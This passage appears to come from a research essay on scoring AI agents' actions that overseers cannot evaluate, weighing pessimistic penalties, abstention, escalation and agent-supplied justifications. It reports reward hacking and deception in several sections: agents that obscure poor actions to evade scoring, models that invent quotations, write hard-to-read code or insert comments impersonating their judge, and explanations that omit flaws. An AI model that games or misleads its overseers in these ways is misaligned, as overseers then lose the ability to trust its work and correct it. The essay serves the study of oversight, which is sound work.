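where $w_E$ is the probability that the agent gave the twin at the start. If that was one in a thousand, keeping the risk to 1% requires β = 0.99999. Letting the mentor act alone for a long time first would help, because the true world and its twin both gain probability as other models fail.

The theorem doesn't require anyone to describe the event in advance, or even be able to recognise it, which suits an overseer that can't foresee the consequences. But it applies equally to disasters and discoveries. If nobody has ever run a certain kind of rewrite, running one is also an unprecedented event, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably not run one until the mentor has.

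Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent's policy is worth at least as much as its mentor's, and that the probability of asking for help falls to zero. The agent can also do better than its mentor. In one example, the mentor chooses heads or tails by flipping a fair coin, although the reward is 1 for heads and only 1/2 for tails. However pessimistic the agent is, it eventually chooses heads more than half the time. These results hold in the limit and give no bound on how long the agent takes to get there.

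Nobody can run this agent in a realistic setting. Its collection might have to contain something like every computable world model to ensure that it includes the true one, and the agent would have to update all of them and search over every plan. Cohen and Hutter hope that practical approximations will keep some of the benefits. But a smaller collection loses part of the guarantee, because the proof requires a twin for every event the agent should avoid. If none of the scores from an ensemble of five reward models reflects the chance that a rewrite drops rows, taking the lowest score does not help.

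### Doubt about the reward itself

A pessimistic agent can also be uncertain about what its reward measures. Cohen and Hutter consider an agent whose reward is a number that an operator types in. One hypothesis is that the reward is whatever number is entered at the keyboard, and another is that it measures how satisfied the operators are. An ordinary agent might seize the keyboard to find out which is right. A pessimistic agent that takes both hypotheses seriously would leave the keyboard alone, because seizing it would score badly under the second. Cohen and Hutter present this as an informal argument, not a result.

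Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had built a method on a similar idea in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017). Their agent treats the reward function that a designer wrote as evidence about what the designer wanted, and assumes only that it led to good behaviour in the situations the designer had in mind. In their main example, a robot crosses a small map whose designer thought about grass and dirt paths but not about lava, which did not appear in the training maps. The designer would have written the same reward whether lava was good or bad, so the agent cannot infer from it how to value lava. The agent remains unsure, plans for a bad case and goes round the lava. In simulations, it mostly avoided the lava, while agents that took the written reward literally often walked into it.

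This means that a reward that has worked well so far gives an overseer only weak evidence about situations it has never covered. If every earlier speed-up left the data intact, a reward based on running time would have worked well whether or not anyone cared about lost rows. The same caution would also keep the robot away from a harmless shortcut made of a material the designer had not considered.

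### What pessimism guarantees when data are fixed

An overseer that can't test an action is in much the same position as a program that must learn from a fixed record of past decisions. For such programs, *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2021) proposes subtracting from each estimate a penalty that is, with high probability, at least as large as the estimate's error.

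A single decision shows how the argument works. Let *v* be the true value of an action, $\hat v$ the estimate and Γ the penalty. Let *a*\* be the best action, and let *â* be the one with the highest penalised score. Then

$$v(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat v(\hat a) - \Gamma(\hat a) \;\ge\; \hat v(a^*) - \Gamma(a^*) \;\ge\; v(a^*) - 2\,\Gamma(a^*)$$

The first and last steps hold because the penalty is at least as large as the error, and the middle one holds because *â* has the highest penalised score. So the overseer loses at most twice the penalty on the best action, however badly it misjudges the others. Without the penalty, the possible loss also includes the error on whichever action it chose, and searching for high scores tends to find actions with large errors. Jin and colleagues prove a version of this for decisions made over many steps, and show that for a standard class of problems no method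 could do much better with the same data.

If Γ is two standard deviations, it is 0.10 for the index and 1.00 for the rewrite. The overseer then loses at most 0.20 if the index is the best action. If the rewrite is best, the bound is 2.00, which is useless because values in this example only run from −0.35 to 0.9. Pessimism therefore guarantees that the loss is small when the overseer already knows a lot about the best action, but guarantees almost nothing when it doesn't. Even the first guarantee depends on the penalty being large enough, and an overseer that is overconfident about unfamiliar actions will set it too low.

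### Tests on language models

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) applied these ideas to language models. It compared three ways to combine the scores of several reward models: the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a multiple of the variance. The five scores given earlier ranged from 0.55 to 0.65 for the index and from 0 to 1.00 for the rewrite. The mean favours the rewrite (0.65 to 0.60), while the lowest score favours the index (0.55 to 0), as does the mean minus the variance (0.60 to 0.49). According to Hahami and colleagues, the two pessimistic rules reduced reward hacking, but the lowest score can do worse than the mean if the ensemble is small or its members make similar errors, because it discards every score but one.

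Later work has often studied pessimism when selecting among finished answers. A common method, Best-of-*N*, draws *N* answers from a language model and returns the one with the highest score. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, analysed how much this loses compared with a good way of answering. Leaving out constants and logarithms, their bound on the loss is

$$\frac{C}{N} + \varepsilon\sqrt{N}$$

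Here *C* is larger when good answers are rarer in the model's output, and ε is the reward model's typical error. As *N* grows, the first part shrinks because a larger sample is more likely to contain a good answer, and the second part grows because the sample is also more likely to contain a bad answer that the reward model overrates. With *C* = 10 and ε = 0.01, the bound is about 1 for ten answers, 0.2 for a hundred and 1 again for ten thousand. Huang and colleagues prove that the loss itself grows this way in some cases.

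Their alternative gives each answer a weight equal to how far its score exceeds a threshold, divided by a number that sets how cautious the method is. They choose the threshold so that the weights average 1, then pick an answer at random with probability proportional to its weight. Suppose four answers score 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the caution setting is 0.2. The threshold is then 0.33, and the chances of selection are 0, 8%, 33% and 58%. A single overrated answer can no longer win every time. If the caution setting suits the problem, the loss is around $\varepsilon\sqrt{C}$, or about 0.03 with the values of $\varepsilon$ and $C$ above, and drawing more answers doesn't raise it above that level.

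This method doesn't measure the uncertainty of each answer. It is pessimistic because it limits how much weight any one kind of answer can gain over its share in the model's normal output. Huang and colleagues tested it with 8,192 answers per question from a small model, Phi-3-Mini. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, accuracy changed as follows compared with the model's ordinary answers:

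| Reward model | Pessimistic selection | Best-of-*N* |
|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9% | −5.6% |
| Gemma (2 billion) | +5.6% | +4.1% |
| Llama (3 billion) | +12.0% | +12.1% |
| ArmoRM (7 billion) | +12.4% | +13.1% |

Pessimism prevented real damage with the weakest reward model and made little difference with the others. The comparison also favours pessimism, because the team chose the best caution setting for it but not the best *N* for the rival method. Pessimism usually did better on harder mathematics and on exam questions, but many of the gaps were within the margin of error.

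Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, penalise each answer for being unusual. They train a second network to predict the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. When its prediction is poor, the answer is probably unlike those it has seen, so they deduct points in proportion to the error. They trained this network only on answers to GSM8K problems and then tested it on two harder sets as well. The table gives the percentage of correct answers when selecting from 512, with the best result at any sample size in brackets:

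| Task | Reward only | Penalty only | Reward and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.5 (79.3) | 80.3 (81.3) | 81.1 (82.6) |
| MATH-500 | 8.5 (11.5) | 11.9 (13.6) | 10.1 (12.3) |
| BigBench-Hard | 1.7 (17.3) | 22.1 (22.9) | 11.0 (18.5) |

On the two harder sets, ignoring the reward model and taking the most ordinary answer worked best. Yu and colleagues explain that the reward model's biases dominate its scores on problems much harder than those it was trained on. Part of the gain also seems to come from penalizing answers in the wrong format. In one of their examples, the reward model ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and adding the penalty moved it to 996th. The answer had not used the required format, and they think this is probably why the penalty lowered its rank. In the other example, a correct answer in the right format rose from 976th to first. Unusual answers are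 often wrong in a task like this, and the tests don't show what the penalty does to an answer that is unusual because it is better.

A third approach makes the reward model itself pessimistic. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) repeatedly find the answers that the reward model currently scores highest and train it to lower those scores, while still requiring it to predict people's recorded preferences, so an answer keeps a high score only if the preference data support it.

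The team then trained an agent. Such training normally includes a penalty for drifting from the starting model, measured by KL divergence. When the team left out that penalty, an AI judge preferred the agent's summaries to human ones 7.2% of the time with the ordinary reward model and 40.8% of the time with the pessimistic one. However, the ordinary reward model with the usual penalty reached 40.2%, so on this task pessimism could replace the penalty but improved on it only slightly. The gain was larger in a second task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone, where the pessimistic method scored 98.3 and the usual one 91.8.

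The summarising agent trained on pessimistic rewards also moved much further from the reference model than the one trained with the drift penalty, with a KL divergence of 114 compared with 9.2. So a pessimistic reward does not always keep an agent close to where it started, which matters for the later question of whether pessimism amounts to imitation.

All these language models had under 4 billion parameters, and the reward models scored finished answers. No overseer in these tests had to predict the consequences of one step in a longer plan.

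### Wei Dai's proposal and Christiano's reply

Dai asked why the overseer shouldn't simply give a low rating to an action whose rationale it can't see. He accepted that this would limit the agent to the overseer's own level, but he thought the limit would be temporary, because Christiano planned to strengthen the overseer in stages. The overseer would consult AI systems it had already trained, and the stronger overseer would then be used to train the next system. Christiano calls this amplification.

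Christiano replied that an action can have good consequences because of regularities that are very hard to discover. He found it plausible that people depend on such regularities whenever they act intelligently. An agent that earns approval only for what its overseer understands can never use them, so it will lose out to agents trained without that restriction. Amplification might not solve this until the agent is much more capable, and by then more sophisticated actions would work for reasons that are even harder to discover.

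Dai then asked why the overseer couldn't approve the action if the record showed that it works. Christiano answered that accepting "well it worked, didn't it?" as a justification brings back the original danger, because the agent may know why the action only looked good.

The penalty on uncertainty is milder here than a rule that demands a rationale. The unexplained Sunday restart has worked for years, so its forecast is good, its standard deviation is small, and it scores well at any reasonable *k*. The penalty rules out an action with neither a record nor an explanation, like the rewrite. This answers part of Christiano's objection, but it also allows the danger he described. An overseer that sees only the running time would become more and more certain that a rewrite that drops rows is good. Christiano accepted that an overseer needs reasoning of the form "things like this have worked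 before", and that the risk therefore exists even if the overseer never waits for the outcome of the action it is scoring.

Another participant objected that low ratings for confusing actions do nothing about harmful plans that come with a normal-looking explanation. Any form of default pessimism has this limit, because it lowers a score only when the overseer has doubts.

### Will stronger overseers catch up?

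For a single action, they often can. Once someone has read the code of the rewrite, the standard deviation falls to almost zero, and the score becomes either about 0.9 or about −0.35. If the rewrite is sound, being pessimistic until then has lost about 0.3 a night, which may be acceptable to avoid risking the data.

Huang and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since pessimism was most useful with the weakest reward model and hardly mattered with the strongest two. But the model that wrote the answers stayed the same, whereas Christiano's argument is about an agent that improves along with its overseer. His argument therefore depends on whether checking actions gets easier as fast as finding them does. Formal mathematics is a favourable case, because a program can check a proof line by line however hard it was to find. Much less favourable cases include a business plan whose effects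 take years to appear and an action that the agent prefers because of faint patterns across its whole training data. Dai suggested giving the overseer access to the same data, and Christiano replied that nothing guarantees the overseer could use the data as well as the agent does.

A more capable overseer may also be worse at noticing that an action is unfamiliar. Yu and colleagues found that larger networks predicted the reward model's activity more accurately but were worse at detecting novelty, because they had also become good at predicting unusual answers. Final accuracy on GSM8K was 78–80% with the larger networks and 81–82% with the smaller ones. An overseer could likewise stop recognizing an action as unfamiliar before it has learned to judge it.

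Low scores also make the agent stop proposing an action, so a stronger overseer introduced a year later may never see it. A developer who expects overseers to improve should record the actions that lost points only because of uncertainty and have the new overseer score them again.

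## What happens if the overseer declines to score?

An overseer that cannot judge the unknown rewrite can decline to score it, or pass it to someone with time to read the code, rather than turn its doubt into a low score. But a training algorithm works with numbers, so it must then fill in a score, leave the action out, or wait for a better-informed overseer to score it.

Suppose the agent samples four actions for one task. The overseer scores three of them 0.6, 0.6 and 0.2, and declines to score the fourth. Training makes each action more or less likely according to its score minus the group average, as in GRPO but without dividing by the standard deviation.

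| What happens to the unscored action | Group average | Push on each 0.6 | Push on the 0.2 | Push on the unscored action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trainer fills in 0 | 0.35 | +0.25 | −0.15 | −0.35 |
| The trainer leaves it out | 0.47 | +0.13 | −0.27 | none |
| A reviewer scores it 0.9 | 0.58 | +0.03 | −0.38 | +0.33 |
| A reviewer scores it −0.35 | 0.26 | +0.34 | −0.06 | −0.61 |

### Filling in a number

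Scoring the unjudged action as zero here discourages it more than the action the overseer judged to be poor, even though zero looks neutral. The result is an unintended and harsh form of default pessimism.

If the other scores are negative, the effect reverses. Suppose a stricter overseer subtracts 1 from every score, giving −0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. With 0 filled in for the unscored action, the average is −0.4, so that action gets a push of +0.4 and the two actions that scored −0.4 get none. The agent then learns to seek out actions the overseer can't judge. A reward model's scores have no fixed zero, so whether 0 is a high or low score may be accidental. Filling in the average of the other scores avoids this problem and has the same effect as leaving the action out.

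Training software can give an unscored response a 0 without anyone having decided that it should. Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the manual for an open-source training tool, explains that a reward function may return nothing for some responses, and that the trainer then ignores that function for those responses. This works if another reward function scores them. If none does, the tool's code, *grpo_trainer.py*, by default sums the missing scores to 0 and counts that 0 towards the group average. Under an alternative setting, the code subtracts the average before it fills in the 0, so training neither encourages nor discourages the response.

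An agent's behavior can depend heavily on the score that stands for "no answer". *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) trained a small language model on problems with numerical answers. A correct answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored −λ, so answering had the higher expected score only if the model's accuracy was above λ/(1+λ). With λ at a quarter of a critical level, the model declined to answer only 1–3% of 500 new problems. With λ at four times the critical level, it declined 99% or more. Declining was then better on average, because answering scored higher only above an accuracy of 0.90, and the model's accuracy when it answered reached only about 0.8. But the model also declined every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training, including those where answering would have scored higher.

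*TIAR* (2026) makes a similar point about a common scheme that gives +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. Abstaining then has the higher expected reward whenever the chance of being right is below one half. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026) adjusts the reward for giving up to control how often the model does so. Although the agent abstains in these experiments and the overseer abstains here, an agent that can choose actions its overseer cannot judge faces much the same incentive.

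Some theoretical work distinguishes a missing reward from a reward of zero. In an example from *Beyond Optimism* (2024), an agent can press a button to see its rewards, but is penalized for as long as the monitoring is on. The best policy is to go straight to the goal with the monitoring off, because reaching the goal is worth just as much when the agent doesn't see the reward. Similarly, a missing score reflects what the overseer knows rather than the action's value. If some rewards can never be observed, the designer needs a further assumption about them. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) looks for the policy that does best in the worst case, which is again a pessimistic approach.

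### Leaving the action out

Leaving the action out seems more honest. The agent's tendency to propose such rewrites then depends on its earlier training and on how it generalises from the actions the overseer did score. This may be acceptable if earlier training made the agent sensible about databases.

However, the agent now gets credit only for its average score among the actions that the overseer scores:

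$$\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \mid \text{scored}] = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{score} \times \mathbf{1}_{\text{scored}}]}{P(\text{scored})}$$

where $\mathbf{1}_{\text{scored}}$ is 1 if the action gets a score and 0 otherwise. Nothing in this formula rewards the agent for staying where the overseer can judge it. If the agent takes the 0.6 action half the time and the 0.2 action half the time, its average is 0.4. If it replaces the 0.2 action with one that the overseer can't judge, its average rises to 0.6. So an agent can improve its average by making its poor actions obscure.

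A similar case has come up in training language models to write long solutions. Training usually sets a maximum length, and a solution that reaches it stops before the final answer, so nobody can tell whether the reasoning was going well. *DAPO* (2025) reports that scoring these solutions low punishes sound reasoning for being long, and that leaving them out made training more stable and improved results.

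*EasyPPO* (2026) found the danger in a related method, PPO, which trains a second network, the critic, to predict rewards. When unfinished solutions were left out of training for both the agent and the critic, the reward among finished solutions rose, but eventually almost every solution ran over the limit and the overall reward stayed low. As above, this happened because the method optimised reward among finished solutions and did nothing to encourage finishing. The paper proposes leaving unfinished solutions out of the agent's updates but keeping them in the critic's training.

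Whether it helps to leave unscored actions out of training seems to depend on why the score is missing. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared leaving out unfinished solutions with giving them a negative reward, at four length limits. Leaving them out helped at about 8,000 tokens (word fragments), helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, the negative reward worked better. A short limit stops many good solutions, but a solution that is still unfinished after 32,000 tokens has probably gone wrong. The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) also supports the negative reward, which made solutions use tokens more efficiently without limiting later improvement. By the same logic, an overseer should leave out an action it cannot judge only if the difficulty of judging it is not a sign that the action is bad.

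Declining to score can also leave too little data to learn from. In one training run described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), so many solutions reached the limit that leaving them out discarded most of the batch. Too few scored attempts remained in each group to compare, and learning stalled without any error message. The team raised the limit so that good solutions could finish. Similarly, if the overseer can score only one of the four actions, that action's score is the group average, so training neither encourages nor discourages it. The equivalent fix here is a better overseer, which is harder to achieve than a higher limit.

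### When abstaining is worth the cost

The classic rule for when to abstain comes from pattern recognition. Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, considered a system that may reject an input instead of classifying it. Suppose a mistake costs 1, a rejection costs *c*, and the system's best guess is right with probability *p*. Guessing has an expected cost of 1 − *p*, so the system should reject the input when

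$$1 - p > c$$

If the penalty for rejection is 0.2, the system should guess only when it is at least 80% sure. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) lets the penalty vary from case to case. That suits an overseer, because a reviewer might need ten minutes for one action and a week for another.

The rule depends on *p* being accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that the rule no longer gives the best balance between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are inaccurate, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. Suppose an overseer is 85% confident about a kind of unfamiliar action but is right only 60% of the time. With *c* = 0.2, it will keep scoring these actions at an expected loss of 0.40 each, twice the loss from abstaining.

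Chow's rule in this form also treats all mistakes as equally bad. In the database example, wrongly choosing the rewrite (N) over the index (F) costs 0.60 − (−0.35) = 0.95, while wrongly choosing the index costs only 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30. The expected losses are

- choosing N: 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19
- choosing F: 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.24

If a reviewer can find out which kind of rewrite N is, the overseer can choose N if it is sound and F if it loses data, which is worth 0.8 × 0.90 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.84. Without the review, the best it can do is N's mean of 0.65. The review is therefore worth up to 0.19 for one night, which is the expected loss it removes. The code will be the same tomorrow, so one careful reading can be worthwhile even if the effort outweighs a single night's benefit many times over.

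A review is worth something only if it could change the decision, and a large standard deviation doesn't guarantee that. If a sound rewrite were worth only 0.50, the overseer would choose the index whatever the reviewer found, so reviewing N would be worth nothing even though N would still be very uncertain. Reviewing the index is worth only about 0.004 (assuming a bell curve), because the index would rarely turn out good enough to beat N's mean. An overseer that sends its most uncertain actions to reviewers will therefore waste some of their time.

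Reviewers also make mistakes. A reviewer who catches half the faulty rewrites and never rejects a sound one provides half the benefit, about 0.10. Each rejection of a sound rewrite loses 0.30.

### Passing the action to a better overseer

Researchers call the general problem learning to defer to an expert. A first judge should pass a case on when the expert's chance of being right exceeds its own by more than a set penalty for asking. *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?* (2023) explains that Chow's rule is the special case in which the expert is always right. When the expert is fallible, the first judge can't decide from its doubt alone. If it has a 60% chance of being right and the expert has 62%, asking gains only 0.02, which doesn't justify a penalty of 0.05. Gaps this small can easily occur with AI overseers, because strong judges tend to make the same mistakes.

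Escalation is compatible with MONA as long as the score doesn't depend on what the action led to. A reviewer can read the rewritten code, but cannot run it on the live database and score the result.

In *Trust or Escalate*, Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024) built a chain of AI judges that compares pairs of responses and comes with a guarantee. A cheap model judges first. If its confidence is below a threshold, a stronger model takes over, and if the strongest model is also unsure, the chain gives no verdict. The researchers estimate a judge's confidence by showing it a few examples of different people's preferences and checking how far its verdicts then agree with each other.

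The guarantee comes from how they set the thresholds. They take a few hundred pairs with known human preferences, start from a very strict threshold and lower it step by step. At each step they calculate the highest rate of disagreement with people that is plausible given the data, stopping before it exceeds the limit. Suppose 200 pairs pass the threshold and the judge disagrees with people on 20 of them. The observed rate is 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be about 13%, so this threshold would meet a target of 85% agreement but not 90%.

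On conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, GPT-4 agreed with people about 78% of the time when it judged every pair. With a target of 85% agreement, the chain judged 63% of the pairs, and GPT-4 gave 17.5% of those verdicts. The chain met the target in 91% of 1,000 random trials, close to the 90% it was designed for. On summaries, with a target of 90% agreement, it judged 56% of the pairs.

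To achieve this reliability, the judges abstained on 37% of the pairs in one test and 44% in the other. Some of these abstentions reflect differences in taste, which a better-informed reviewer cannot settle. On the Chatbot Arena pairs where the judges abstained, an average of 82% of human annotators sided with the majority, compared with 90% on the rest.

The proof also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the pairs used to set the thresholds. Jung and colleagues tested this by judging responses from models that had contributed nothing to those pairs, and the guarantee still held. This is encouraging, but the responses were all ordinary chatbot answers, and none came from an agent being trained against the judges. Such an agent would gradually find the cases where the judges are confident and wrong.

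Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, did use escalation during training. A fast reward model compares pairs of responses and sends the uncertain pairs to DeepSeek-R1, a much slower model that reasons before it answers. They measure only epistemic uncertainty, since a stronger judge can do little about the rest. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on RM-Bench, a set of pairs in which the style of the responses is often misleading:

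| Share of pairs sent to the strong judge | Most uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 68.0 | 68.0 |
| 11% | 71.6 | 70.0 |
| 27% | 76.6 | 73.5 |
| 44% | 81.9 | 77.1 |
| All | 88.1 | 88.1 |

Choosing pairs for the strong judge by uncertainty clearly works better than choosing them at random, but no small set of hard pairs accounts for most of the errors. Even after 44% of the pairs had gone to the strong judge, accuracy was 6 points below what that judge achieved alone. The uncertain pairs also took it longer, so judging that 44% took 53% of the time needed for all the pairs.

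The benefit to the trained agent was smaller. On Arena-Hard, a test of open-ended requests, an agent trained with the reward model alone won 28.1% of its comparisons. Sending the most uncertain 18% of pairs to the strong judge during training raised this to 29.8%, compared with 28.5% for a similar number of random pairs. This shows that escalation can work during training, but the agent was giving finished answers to everyday requests, which the strong judge could usually score more accurately than the reward model. The strong judge may also misjudge actions whose consequences are unforeseeable.

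### Learning from each answer

The first overseer will need to escalate less often if it learns from every answer and can score similar actions itself next time. Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) studied learners of this kind in *Knows What It Knows*. For each case, the learner must either make a prediction or say "I don't know", in which case it sees the answer. With high probability, all its predictions must be accurate, and it can say "I don't know" only a limited number of times.

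In one of their examples, a bar owner wants to predict fights. One customer starts a fight on every visit unless a certain other customer is there to prevent it. With ten customers there are 1,024 possible groups, and an owner who memorised results might have to say "I don't know" about each one. But there are only 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker. An owner who keeps a list of the pairs that are still possible, and predicts only when every pair on it implies the same outcome, says "I don't know" fewer than 90 times.

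An overseer that must never be wrong can have to abstain far more often than it would otherwise make mistakes. Suppose an action is safe only if it has certain features, and the overseer has to learn which of 40 candidates those are. An overseer that marks an action unsafe when in doubt, and is told about each mistake, makes at most 41 mistakes, while one that may never be wrong might have to say "I don't know" about a million times. This is an argument for default pessimism over abstention, but it depends on somebody correcting the mistakes, and an overseer that rejects a good rewrite usually doesn't find out that it was good.

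When outcomes depend partly on chance, the overseer must observe more of them before it can score. Estimating the success rate of a new kind of action to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, takes about 185 observed results by the formula Li and colleagues give. All the guarantees of accuracy assume that the true rule is among those the learner considers. A bar owner who never considers that there might be a second troublemaker will make confident mistakes if there is one.

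In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) considered an agent for which a single mistake could be irreparable. At each step the agent either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximise the product of these probabilities over all steps. An agent with a 99.9% chance of avoiding catastrophe at each of 1,000 steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding it throughout. The agent never sees these probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers.

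They first prove a negative result. In general, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one. They then prove that an agent can bring both its rate of asking and its total extra risk compared with the mentor's towards zero, given two further conditions. (Unlike Cohen and Hutter's agent, this one doesn't have to keep probabilities over whole models of the world.)

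One condition is that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family simple enough to learn. A family is simple enough if no sequence of cases could force a good learner to make more than a fixed number of mistakes. If the cases are random enough that an adversary cannot pick each one exactly, a weaker limit on the family's complexity is sufficient.

The other condition, local generalisation, applies to the negative result too. What the mentor did in a similar situation must be nearly as safe in the present one. If *x* is the present situation, *x′* an earlier one and π(*x′*) the mentor's action there, then

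$$|\mu(x, \pi(x)) - \mu(x, \pi(x'))| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the right-hand side is the distance between the two situations times a constant *L*. This condition can be hard to meet in software. Two nightly tasks can look almost identical but differ in one setting that makes a rewrite safe for the first and destructive for the second. The condition holds only if some description of the tasks places them far apart, and the agent must be able to compare situations using that description. The result also compares the agent only with its mentor, so it provides little assurance when the mentor can't foresee the consequences either.

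### More hard cases than reviewers

Declining to score works best when unfamiliar actions are rare. Suppose a training run produces 10,000 actions a day and the overseer abstains on 37% of them, the share left without a verdict in the Chatbot Arena test. If each review takes 20 minutes, one person can do 24 in a working day, so the team needs more than 150 reviewers. The agent also keeps changing during training, so a score that arrives a week later applies to something an older version did.

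With fewer reviewers, the team has to choose which reviews to do. It can start with those most likely to change a decision, and it can group similar actions so that one reading of the code settles dozens of related rewrites. Choosing the most ambiguous cases is riskier. *Reliable prediction*, an online essay about systems that learn to predict human judgements, warns that this can lead to strange questions instead of informative ones.

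Actions the reviewers don't reach still have no score, and if the trainer leaves them out, the agent can again gain from making its actions hard to evaluate. Random checks can partly fix this. If reviewers score a random 5% of the unscored actions and the trainer counts each of those 20 times, the average training update from these actions is roughly what a full review would have given. The individual updates are very noisy, so this method needs a lot of data.

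The team could also subtract the cost of each review from the agent's score. If the deduction is 0.10, a sound rewrite still earns 0.80 and beats the index. If it is 0.35, the rewrite earns 0.55 and loses, so the agent learns to keep adding indexes, even though a single review could have improved every night that followed.

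## Can the agent earn approval by justifying the action?

The agent that proposes the rewrite may know more about it than any reviewer. To use that knowledge, the overseer can start from a low score and let the agent raise it by explaining why the action will work. Farquhar and colleagues allow this under MONA because the explanation comes before anyone has seen what the action does, but they warn that such justifications can make single-step reward hacking more likely.

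### An explanation as evidence

Suppose sound rewrites come with an explanation that convinces the overseer 90% of the time, and faulty ones 30% of the time. Before any explanation, the odds that the rewrite is sound are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4 to 1. A convincing explanation multiplies them by the ratio of the two rates:

$$\frac{0.8}{0.2} \times \frac{0.9}{0.3} = 4 \times 3 = 12$$

Odds of 12 to 1 mean a probability of 0.92. The expected value of the rewrite rises from 0.65 to 0.80, and its standard deviation falls from 0.50 to 0.33. The rewrite now scores higher than the index for any *k* below about 0.72, up from 0.11. A very cautious overseer with *k* = 1 would still prefer the index, which scores 0.55 to the rewrite's 0.47.

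A missing or unconvincing explanation lowers the probability that the rewrite is sound to 0.36 and the rewrite's value to about 0.10. If an overseer ignores the penalty, approves the rewrite when the explanation is convincing, and otherwise chooses the index, it gets an average value of 0.76, compared with 0.65 without explanations and 0.84 with a perfect review of the code. Explanations this informative therefore provide more than half the benefit of a perfect review for little effort.

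All of this depends on the gap between 90% and 30%, and training tends to close it:

| Faulty rewrites with a convincing explanation | Chance that an explained rewrite is sound | Its expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.97 | 0.87 |
| 30% | 0.92 | 0.80 |
| 60% | 0.86 | 0.72 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.65 |

Training rewards a convincing explanation whether or not the rewrite is sound. Explanations of sound rewrites already convince the overseer nine times out of ten, so the agent can improve mostly by explaining faulty ones more convincingly. If it learns to explain both equally well, its explanations no longer help the overseer tell them apart. The overseer will then keep valuing explained rewrites at 0.80 when they are worth 0.65, unless someone regularly checks a random sample of explained actions and remeasures how often the explanations of sound and faulty ones convince it.

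### Does training teach persuasion?

The best-known evidence that an agent can earn approval by justifying its action comes from *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained language models to score well on stand-ins for human ratings, then gave people three minutes to judge an answer about a long story and ten to judge a program. People approved more answers after training, but the answers were hardly more accurate. On questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers that people accepted rose from 41% to 65% in one version of the story task, and by 18 percentage points for programs. The models had learned to invent or cherry-pick quotations, and to write programs that were hard to read but passed the simple tests a person would try.

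A later review of the code, ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious faults in the story task. The reward model never received the story, and in 86–88% of cases the model being trained received too short an excerpt to work out the answer. When the reviewers reran one of the task's two versions with the full story, a newer language model and room for it to reason, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the reward hacking disappeared. They did not repeat the human study or rerun the programming task, where the truncation was less severe.

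The original result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary training, but it may be better evidence about actions with unpredictable consequences. The reward model could not check the answer and the agent usually could not find it, so training could improve little except how persuasive the agent's arguments were. An overseer that scores explanations of actions it can't evaluate is in much the same position as that reward model.

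An agent can also persuade a judge to approve wrong answers when the judge has all the information it needs to check them. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition-style mathematics. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, read each solution and judged whether the final answer was right. The reward kept rising during training, but accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell. The agent learned to sound authoritative, to declare problems flawed, and to insert comments that impersonated the judge. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. Forecasts about an unfamiliar action give an agent more freedom to mislead, because a judge cannot check them step by step as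 it can check mathematics.

### Christiano's two objections

Dai suggested to Christiano that the agent could explain actions that the overseer can't understand. The agent would output its reasons along with the action, and the overseer would use them as a hint when judging the action. Christiano saw two problems with this.

One problem is that the overseer sometimes needs a hint about why an action is bad, and an agent that earns approval by justifying its actions has no reason to give one. For example, the agent could accurately report that its rewritten code reads each row once and finishes in a quarter of the time, but leave out that the code skips rows with no customer number.

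An agent can also know things from complicated regularities in its training data that no hint could convey to the overseer. An agent trained on millions of database tasks might be right that a certain rewrite is safe but unable to give a reason that a person could follow. It could cite its record of success instead, but then the overseer again faces the danger that the agent knows why the record is misleading.

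Omitted drawbacks let more faulty actions pass, which raises the 30%. The 90% falls when the overseer rejects good actions because nobody can put the knowledge behind them into words. Measures against omission don't necessarily help with this second problem, and a stricter demand for reasons makes it worse.

Harmful plans with normal-looking explanations remain a problem here too. Dai thought further training might remove a hidden harmful goal, since a similar agent that cared only about looking good would win more approval. But he expected that optimising too hard for looking good would exploit flaws in the overseer's judgement, as happened to Kenton and colleagues' judge.

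### A second model that argues against the action

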